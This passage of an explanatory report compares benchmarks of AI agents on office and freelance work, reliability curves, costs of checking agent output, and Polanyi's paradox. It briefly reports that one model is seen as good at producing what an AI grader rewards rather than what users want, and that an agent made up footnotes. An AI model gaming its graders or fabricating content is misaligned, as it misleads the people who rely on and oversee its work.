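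The rate also leaves out partial help. A designer may save hours by starting from an agent's floor plan and correcting it, but that plan counts as a failure in the index. The rate can also overstate the savings. A client who hands over a hundred projects does not know in advance which 41 will come back acceptable, so the savings depend on how much time and money it takes to check the work.

Brand and Burnham expect that agents with high scores on such tests will change people's jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Their main reason is that each project comes with everything the agent needs and is unconnected to a wider business. Freelance projects are close to the best case for a drop-in worker, because the client is already used to sending a brief to a stranger and paying for the result. The furniture importer's invoice clerk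 rarely receives a brief as complete as the one for the apartment, and her work does not end when she sends a file.

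## Tests on tasks from salaried jobs

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index produce visual or audio work, whereas the furniture importer's clerk, like most office workers, mainly produces spreadsheets, emails and reports. Several tests now cover office work, and agents' results range from better than an experienced professional to almost complete failure. The results vary partly because some tests require the agent to find out more for itself.

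### GDPval

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test named after gross domestic product (*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

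Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a task in which a police firearms training coordinator has to write a formal report to the chief about buying new rifles. In another task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards and prepares a quote from a price list. Experts took about seven hours per task on average.

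Other experts then compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. They choose the one they prefer or call it a tie, and explain their choice in writing. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins or ties, so a score of 50% is slightly below parity. If judges call 14% of comparisons ties, two equally good professionals would each win 43% and score 57%.

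The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Snorkel AI's *GDPval* puts the top score at about 48%, so judges still preferred the professional slightly more than half the time. OpenAI sells models itself, so a competitor's model coming first is some reason to trust the test. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Judges preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's.

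The judges say which of two documents is better, so 74% is not the share of the work that an employer could have used as it stood. A model can win with a flawed report if the professional's is worse, or lose with a usable one if the professional's is better. Appearance may also have influenced the judges. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) noted that models were far behind people when the output was plain text, and suggested that neat layouts raised their scores in other formats. More than 80% of the outputs were PDFs, Excel files or other formatted documents.

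Some tasks have also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of them assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model working later can look up what happened.

OpenAI has since built a successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 5.3 points over its predecessor. These gains don't show how well the models did overall, since a rise of 6.2 points could be from 30% to about 36% or from 80% to about 86%. The longer assignments address one weakness of the original, but the new test is internal, so outsiders cannot rerun it or look for faults in its tasks as they did with the original's published ones.

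### Why 74% and 4% came in the same month

In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro's score on GDPval was 74%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Both tests compare the agent's work with a professional's, give credit for a tie, and provide the agent with everything it needs and access to the web. The grading and the completeness of the instructions therefore explain little of the gap, although evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also had to consider whether a client would accept the work.

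The index's freelance projects took people about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, which Brand and Burnham consider part of the explanation. But longer projects within the index were not harder for agents, so length probably mattered less than the kind of output. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the index excludes content writing, so the two tests hardly overlap.

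One freelance project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five product animations, all made from photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. An agent has to get the shape right from several angles and keep it consistent across the animations, and any mistake in the model carries into them. A written report has to be consistent too, but language models have had far more training on text. The agents tested on freelance projects also worked on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run, so they had to use weaker substitutes.

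A third test from the same period, APEX-Agents, has much shorter tasks than the other two. Its maker, Mercor, recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours on average. One task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. Most tasks require only a written answer, which an AI grader checks against a list of facts. The best score in February was 30%.

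In APEX-Agents, the agent works in folders with duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients, and it has to decide which ones matter. This probably helps explain why a two-hour task in APEX-Agents was harder than a seven-hour one in GDPval. Mercor also used language models to make the tasks more difficult, and checking work against a list of required facts is stricter than comparing it with a colleague's, as GDPval does.

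### AA-Briefcase and the scattered files

AA-Briefcase has the same sort of clutter on a much larger scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models, introduced the test in June 2026 in *Announcing AA-Briefcase*. Sacra's *Enterprise Agent Benchmarking Competition* describes the company as moving toward helping businesses compare models on their own kinds of work. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months building four projects for the test, each simulating several weeks of work.

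The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including Slack threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports. They include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some files contradict each other. An agent may have to search hundreds of files to produce a financial model or a board presentation. All 91 tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them.

Each task has a list of pass/fail criteria. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria at launch, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. The announcement gives no score for human professionals, who would presumably miss some criteria too, so the 3% does not measure how far Fable 5 falls short of a competent consultant.

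Weak models overlooked relevant files, produced unusable documents or submitted nothing. Strong models usually delivered work that looked finished but left out a requirement, often one hidden in the source files. If a weak agent did the invoice clerk's job, the monthly report might never arrive, and the manager would notice immediately. A strong agent might send a tidy report that ignored the manager's message from three weeks earlier about recording shipping costs separately, and the manager might not notice until the accounts failed to balance.

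Searching through files accounts for only part of the difficulty. The stronger models passed about 40% of the checks that required five or more files, but only about 55% of those they could answer from the instructions alone. Models at every level often produced incorrect or unfinished analysis.

The models that produced the best-looking work also inspected it most often. Fable 5 looked at images of its files an average of 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 looked 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. Inspection may not have caused all of the difference, since Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also stronger models. But a benefit from inspection would be consistent with the results on freelance projects, where a separate critic improved the agents' work.

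Each task in AA-Briefcase belongs to a project that has been going on for weeks, but the agent starts afresh each time, without the work it handed in earlier. Unlike an employee, it never has to correct a report it wrote in an earlier week or remember a promise it made to a colleague.

Newer models do better, though it is hard to say by how much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings indicates how often one should beat the other. In early November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were effectively tied, with 1813 and 1800 points. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had 1655. On the ordinary Elo scale, Sonnet 5.5's 158-point lead over Opus 5 would mean winning about 71% of comparisons, but the AA-Briefcase rating also includes the share of criteria met, so that percentage is only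 a rough guide.

An Elo rating only compares models with each other, so the ranking could stay the same whether they all improved a great deal or hardly at all. An employer cannot learn from it whether the 3% has become 10% or 40%. Artificial Analysis rates newer models on OpenAI's original GDPval tasks in a similar way, with the same drawback.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam was designed to test the claim that agents were about to overtake people in most jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* quotes Yiyou Sun, one of the test's main authors, as saying there were "predictions everywhere" that this would happen in 2026 or 2027. The University of California, Berkeley, leads the project, with money and contributions from Snorkel AI. Snorkel sells data to AI developers, who have more reason to buy it if their models fail the test.

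More than 250 experts helped to build the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which cover 55 fields, from finance and law to brain imaging. Many supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent gets instructions, files and a computer with professional software, and it can use the screen, write commands or do both. A program then compares the agent's work with a reference that the agent cannot see.

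Checking results with a program avoids some of the problems with AI judges. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi considered GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader rewards, which might not be what the user wants. A fixed check is harder to exploit, but it limits what the test can contain. Sun and colleagues rejected "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because a program could not check the result. They preferred to have the agent reproduce an existing game so that a program could compare the maps and characters, but employers seldom have a finished copy of what they are asking for.

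In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, completing roughly 26% of tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*. It scored below 50% on the easiest of three levels and below 10% on the hardest. Sun and colleagues first reported that the main agents averaged 2.6% on the hardest level, but a later version of their paper puts the average below 1%.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a large improvement by late November. The table gives a few of its results on 122 public tasks, with task counts calculated from the percentages.

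| Model | Fully completed | Tasks out of 122 | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 56 | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 53 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 53 | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 52 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 37 | 48.4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, the leading model, left 66 tasks unfinished. If a finished task earns full credit, the model averaged about 58% on those 66. A client could finish a partly done storyboard by hand, but couldn't use a circuit board with only 58% of its connections in the right place.

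Part of the rise since June comes from a change in the test rather than better models. On the earlier version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* ranking, which had 147 public tasks, Opus 5.5 completed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. On the new version, the same models scored about 5 and 8 points higher, respectively. Developers could also train on the public tasks, although most of the collection remains private.

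OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on this exam when partial credit was counted. IBTimes UK adds that Fable's score covered only 113 tasks, fewer than Astra's, because the ranking excluded nine on which a fallback model had been involved. Full marks on those nine would probably have raised Fable's average by about two points, not enough to close the gap.

Partial credit makes a similar difference on OSWorld 2.0, the test of long computer tasks. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 as fully completing 44.3% of the tasks, more than twice the best score in June. OpenAI had reported a score of 70.2% for the same model with partial credit, on a somewhat different set of tasks.

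Sun and colleagues believe that agents able to pass the whole exam would be good enough for industry to adopt in the professions it covers. But Brand and Burnham's caution about self-contained tasks applies here too. Before a project enters the exam, its author must specify the input files, software, expected result and how to check it. In many jobs, working out those four things takes up much of the day.

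Top scores on most of Snorkel's own tests of company work are lower than on the exam, although the best agent passed 46% of the tasks in the legal test. The best agents passed 18.4% of the tasks on managing a sales operation and 30.5% of the insurance underwriting tasks, where the evidence is incomplete and spread over several places. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks in a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. Kim, the writer who found that Astra easily handled his basic financial spreadsheets, had given it much simpler work.

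### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

An organization can also test an agent on its own work instead of using a benchmark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a test that one of the group's researchers ran in February on three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, judged the results himself and counted a task as done only if he would use the result in practice.

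He first asked Claude Code to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch's model of the economic effects of AI. The model has more than forty parameters, and he guessed the job would take a person several days. Claude Code produced a working site that looked good, but many of its predictions were very different from the real model's, and the site had no way to compare two sets of assumptions. A visitor who did not know the original could easily have trusted the wrong numbers.

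Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote an article for Epoch's newsletter about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. The researcher supplied the idea, the data and earlier articles as examples of style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and gave explanations that he could find no support for. He made around forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would for him. The revisions fixed some problems, but enough small errors remained that he would rather have started again.

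The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, which sends out its newsletter. He found this tedious, and it usually took him about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not reliably copy and paste the text. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

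Of the three tasks, this was the closest to pure computer use, and the agents did it worst, at a time when the best models were about to pass the human score on OSWorld. The researcher cited a METR finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, though they were growing about as fast. He gave the agents a 10% chance of managing this task by the end of 2026, the same chance for the website, and 5% for the article. He put even odds at mid-2028 for this task, around late 2027 for the website, and around the end of 2028 for the article.

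The trial was small, with one person testing three tasks, and he had a personal interest in the result he was judging. With more time, he might have got better work out of the agents. But he knew exactly what good work looked like and had a real use for it, which is rarely true of a benchmark's graders. He did not expect to lose his job as soon as agents could do all three tasks. Even if Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the staff would still have to follow up on a guest's answers during the recording.

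Epoch AI reported again in November 2026, when much stronger models were available. None of the six models it assessed, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee. That result does not show how close they came, but according to Hinchcliffe, the same generation of models was completing over 40% of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index.

The table gives the best score at each date. The percentages measure different things, so a higher score does not necessarily mean an easier test.

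| Test | What the worker is given | What counts as success | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A brief and the necessary files | Experts prefer the work or call it a tie | 74% | February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | A brief and a cluttered set of folders | An AI grader finds the required facts | 30% | February 2026 |
| Epoch AI's trial | A researcher's own tasks and materials | He would use the result | 0 of 3 | February 2026 |
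| AA-Briefcase | A brief and hundreds of scattered files | The work meets every criterion | 3% | June 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | A brief, files and professional software | A program finds the task fully completed | 45.9% | November 2026 |

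## How reliable and how cheap an agent must be to replace a worker

If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake spoils the result, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes the task only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right. This compounding is one reason an agent can do well on short tasks and still fail at much of a job.

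The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can correct itself. The invoice clerk paid an invoice twice but caught the error because a total looked too high. An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of its steps and corrects nine out of ten of them leaves errors in only 0.1% of steps, so it can complete about 90% of 100-step tasks.

### METR's time horizons

Few office tasks divide clearly into steps, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model around eight times on each task in a collection covering small computer tasks, software engineering and machine learning research. METR then fits a curve to the success rates. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A model with a five-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that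 takes a person five hours.

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Most of the new estimates were within the old ones' margins of error. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also measures some models late and skips others, so its figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

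A 50% chance of success is rarely enough for an employer. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Its test set had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

### The half-life model

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

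$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows from

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% reliability. Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of any given length about four years after reaching 50%, if horizons kept doubling every seven months. If they doubled every four months, the gap would be about two years.

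Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit the half-life model. On METR's original tasks its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. For a 27-minute task the model predicts a 94% success rate rather than 80%, so Opus 4.5 failed about three times as often as predicted.

One possible explanation is that agents are most likely to fail early in a task, perhaps because they misunderstand it. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026, after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

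$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ shows how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls if $k$ is smaller. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With a $k$ of 0.6, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower $k$ than other models, which would have explained the gap, but its estimated $k$ was similar to theirs. He was puzzled and thought the data might be noisy.

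A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain the gap. Suppose that Opus 4.5 almost never fails at half of the tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the others. On 27-minute tasks, it would succeed at nearly all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, for an average of 80%. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it would still succeed at nearly all of the easy ones but fail almost all of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. This invented mixture matches both measurements, even though the risk of failure stays constant during each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

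Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve is consistent with both explanations, because the same curve can come from tasks in which the risk falls, stays level or rises. Running each task several times provides more information, because if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that solves a task once will usually solve it again. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the figure of about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

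Zhao found no model whose risk of failure clearly fell during a task. For five leading models, including Opus 4.5, the results on METR's original tasks pointed to a rising risk. This evidence is tentative because the result on METR's newer tasks depended on how METR had obtained the times humans take, and because AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it.

The difference between the curves matters more at high success rates. METR's type of curve, drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.5, gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. Hamilton's type gives 2.5 seconds, and the invented mixture gives about a minute. The half-life model, which does not fit the 80% horizon, gives about four minutes. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", so they are a weak basis for predicting when agents can work unsupervised. Outside software, longer tasks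 may not even be harder, since success on freelance projects did not fall with length.

### Running the same task again

An employer can work around predictable failures. If an agent always fails at Danish invoices and always succeeds at German ones, a person can process the Danish ones. But a person has to check every invoice if the agent fails at one in ten at random.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how predictable agents are. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests web research and file handling, and from a simulation of airline customer service. For each task, they calculated

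$$\text{consistency} = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. Four successes out of five give a score of only 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models they tested. Their overall measure of reliability, which also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and how accurately they judge their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. The agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026, so the results may understate what current agents can do.

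Computer use has the same problem. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5, run ten times on each of OSWorld's short tasks, solved about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, with an average success rate of 70.2%, and solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three of its runs. If every attempt had had the same chance of success regardless of the task, it would have solved only about 35% all three times, so most of its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

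Some of this inconsistency came from vague instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. A manager who writes "Can you sort out the Danish account?" will probably get less consistent work than a benchmark suggests. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

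### When it pays to use an agent

An agent does not have to be highly reliable to be worth using, as long as a person can check its work and redo the failures. Suppose that a person would charge $H$ for a task. The agent costs $A$ per attempt and succeeds with probability $p$, and checking its work costs $V$. If the checker always notices a failure, the average cost of using the agent is

$$A + V + (1-p)H.$$

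This is less than $H$ when

$$pH > A + V.$$

An agent saves money only if its success rate times the cost of having a person do the work exceeds the cost of the agent plus the cost of checking its output. If checking costs 30% as much as having a person do the work and the agent costs another 5%, the agent has to succeed more than 35% of the time. If the agent were free, it would still have to succeed more than 30% of the time.

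The Remote Labor Index provides real figures for most of this. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects on a budget of up to $150 each. If it spent the full $150 and checking cost nothing, a project would have to be worth more than

$$\frac{\$150}{0.158} \approx \$950$$

for the attempt to pay. The professionals charged a median of $200 and an average of $632.60, so even the average project falls short. If checking cost $50, the project would have to be worth more than about $1,270.

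These figures may be too high, because $150 was a ceiling that the Center for AI Safety set high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it. If the actual cost were $50, the threshold without checking would be about $320. The calculation also assumes that the agent is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects. At the full $150, Claude Fable 5.2's reported success rate of 41.3% would give a threshold of about $360, which is below the average price but well above the median.

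A low success rate also means more checking. The first agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, so a client would have to check an average of 40 pieces of work to find one acceptable one. At a 15.8% success rate the number falls to about six, and at 41.3% to between two and three.

Scale Labs' measure of cost savings for the index counts a failed project as saving nothing. A real client would lose money on a failure, because they would have paid both for the agent and for someone to check its work. The measure therefore overstates what a client would save by trying an agent on every project.

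Patwardhan and colleagues did their own calculation for GDPval, comparing an expert who works alone with one who tries a model first and then reviews and repairs its work. If the best model's 74% score from February 2026 were its success rate, checking a seven-hour task could take more than five hours under the break-even rule. But the score measures judges' preferences, and an employer might still reject a document the judges preferred.

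Repairing failed work is often cheaper than starting again. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, the agent costs $5 and checking costs $40. If the person has to redo every failure, the agent must succeed more than 45% of the time to save money. If a repair costs only $60, the required rate falls to about 8%. But a repair can also take more work than a fresh start, as Epoch AI's researcher found when he tried to fix Claude's newsletter article. The accountants who checked and repaired AI drafts of tax returns spent about a third less time than they would have spent preparing the returns themselves.

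### The price of a completed task

AI companies usually charge by the token, but the number of tokens an agent needs varies greatly, so it is hard to predict what a task will cost from token prices. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, gives an example from October.

| Agent | Price per million input and output tokens | Average cost per attempt |
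|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $1.56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 and $10 | $2.45 |

Sol and Argon have the same token prices, but Argon cost about four times as much per attempt. Much of the difference comes from caching, a discount for text the model has recently processed. Argon read about 910,000 tokens per attempt at full price, compared with about 4,000 for Sol. It also wrote nearly six times as many tokens as Sol.

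Long tasks are especially expensive because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model at every turn. *The Harness Effect* (2026) explains that total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads about 5 million tokens over 100 turns and about 20 million over 200. Caching can reduce the price of most of this input to roughly a tenth, but doubling the number of turns can still much more than double the cost.

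The choice of model affects cost even more. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that AA-Briefcase tasks cost from about 4 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 with Claude Fable 5. Since Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of those tasks, each task it fully completed cost more than $1,000.

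A new model can have much higher token prices without costing more per task. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's at its launch. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two cost about the same per coding task, because Astra used a third as many tokens. On a broader set of tests, Astra used only about 10% fewer output tokens and cost 75% more per task.

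Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. A job that today's best agents can already do should therefore become much cheaper to automate within a year or two, though this may not hold for jobs that always need the newest model.

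These estimates come from tests of science questions, math and coding, and the evidence on completed tasks more generally is weaker. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that token prices, adjusted for the models' ability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The August version also reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November. It relied on a single measurement of how many tokens each model used, which could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data covered too few of the same models to test it.

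### Work with hidden errors

The break-even rule so far assumes that the checker notices every failure. Suppose instead that the checker misses a share $m$ of the failures, and that each missed failure costs the employer $D$, whoever is legally liable for it. The agent then pays when

$$pH > A + V + (1-p)\,m\,(D-H).$$

The new term contains $D - H$ because the employer suffers the damage but does not pay a person to redo the work. The rule still assumes that a person would make no mistakes, which favors the person.

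The table applies the rule to two invented tasks. A person would charge $100 for either, and the agent costs $5. The last column shows the employer's gain or loss per task if the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

| Task and check | Cost of checking | Failures missed | Loss from a missed failure | Required success rate | Result at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating vocals from a song, by listening | $5 | 2% | $200 | 12% | $80 gain |
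| Financial report, quick check | $40 | 20% | $5,000 | 95% | $53 loss |
| Financial report, careful check | $70 | 2% | $5,000 | 87% | $5 gain |
| Financial report, no check | $0 | 100% | $5,000 | 98% | $405 loss |

The same agent is well worth using for the song but barely worth using for the report. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A drop-in worker would have to do much of its work without anyone checking it, and for the financial report that requires a success rate of 98%.

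Cheaper models would lower the required success rate only slightly. If the agent's price for the report fell by 90%, to 50 cents, the rate needed with a careful check would fall from 87% to 85%. Cheaper checking would help more, but an AI checker may miss too many failures. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, while people passed 6.25%, so the judge must have accepted at least 12% of the projects that people rejected.

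An agent that fails less often can save the employer less money if its remaining mistakes are harder to find, as they were for the stronger models on AA-Briefcase. Suppose the agent's success rate on the report rises from 90% to 95%, but the careful checker now misses 10% of failures instead of 2%. Then 0.5% of the agent's reports reach the client with a serious error, instead of 0.2%, and the employer's gain of about $5 per report becomes a loss of about $5.

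An agent that could flag its doubtful results would reduce the cost of checking, since a person could check only those. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at estimating how often they were right overall. But on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest had become worse. If an agent correctly estimates that 90% of its results are right but can't identify which ones, the employer still has to check them all.

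## Knowledge that is not written down

A manager who checks an agent's report compares it with many things nobody has written down, such as how much detail the owner will read and what a normal month looks like. If she could tell the agent all this, it could do more of the checking itself. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to think she can't when he wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that a person can study thoroughly how a car works and still be unable to drive.

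Economists later used Polanyi's remark to explain which work computers had taken over and which they had left to people.

### The routine-task model

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Bookkeeping can be demanding, but it was largely routine because its rules already existed. Nobody could write down rules for what a driver sees and does in city traffic, so driving to work was nonroutine, even though it bores most commuters.

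They compared the computer with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One silk portrait of Jacquard took more than 10,000 cards. Somebody had to specify every step in advance for the loom, and the same was true of the computers that businesses were using in 2003.

In their model, an economy makes its output $Q$ from routine labor $L_R$, nonroutine labor $L_N$ and computers $C$:

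$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta}.$$

Computers are perfect substitutes for routine labor, so they add directly to it. They cannot do nonroutine work, but they make it more valuable. If $\beta$ is ½ and cheap computers multiply the routine input by ten while nonroutine labor stays the same, an extra hour of nonroutine work becomes worth about 3.2 times as much ($\sqrt{10}$).

Autor and colleagues tested the model by combining US government ratings of what each occupation requires with employment data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, people did less routine work and more analysis and communication, and the change was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. These shifts were small in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. Autor and colleagues estimated that the model could explain 60% of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and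 1998.

The model explains quite well why firms needed fewer bookkeepers and telephone operators. But in the model, people are needed only as long as machines cannot do nonroutine work. If an AI agent could do that work too, $C$ would add to $L_N$ as well as $L_R$, and no part of the formula would require a person.

### Two ways around Polanyi's paradox

People can break an egg over a bowl, recognize a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph, but they cannot state the rules they follow, so a programmer cannot write those rules into software. Autor (2014) named this problem Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* and described two ways engineers deal with it.

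Autor described one approach, which he called environmental control, as simplifying the surroundings until the machine needs less judgment. In warehouses with robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, the robots only moved shelves across a level floor. People still picked up the goods, because that took dexterity and the ability to recognize objects. Autor compared Google's experimental car of the time to a train on invisible tracks. The car relied on detailed maps that engineers had prepared by hand, and it prompted its human operator to take over when the road did not match the map.

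Offices can do the same. A furniture importer could make every supplier submit invoices through one online form, and simple software could then process most of them. But a firm that does this has redesigned the work, so the software is not a drop-in worker. Forecasts of a drop-in worker therefore depend on machine learning, Autor's other way around the paradox.

With machine learning, a computer infers the rules from examples, so programmers don't have to state them. Autor used the example of recognizing a chair. A programmer who defines a chair by its legs and back will miss some chairs and include some tables, but a program that has studied a huge number of labeled pictures may do better. He was cautious about how far this would go. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, and a person rules it out by thinking about what it would be like to sit on one. Some computer scientists suspected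 that machine learning would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

Language models now write persuasive paragraphs, and driverless taxis operate in several cities. Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can explain is still true, but economists were wrong to conclude from it that a task has to be explained before it can be automated.

Developers of expert systems in the 1980s interviewed specialists and turned their answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the commercial success of those systems as limited. Machine learning instead needs evidence of how people do a task, or at least a way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. For a drop-in worker, it therefore matters whether an employee's knowledge has left a record that an agent can learn from, which depends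 on the kind of knowledge.

### Skills, local facts and group knowledge

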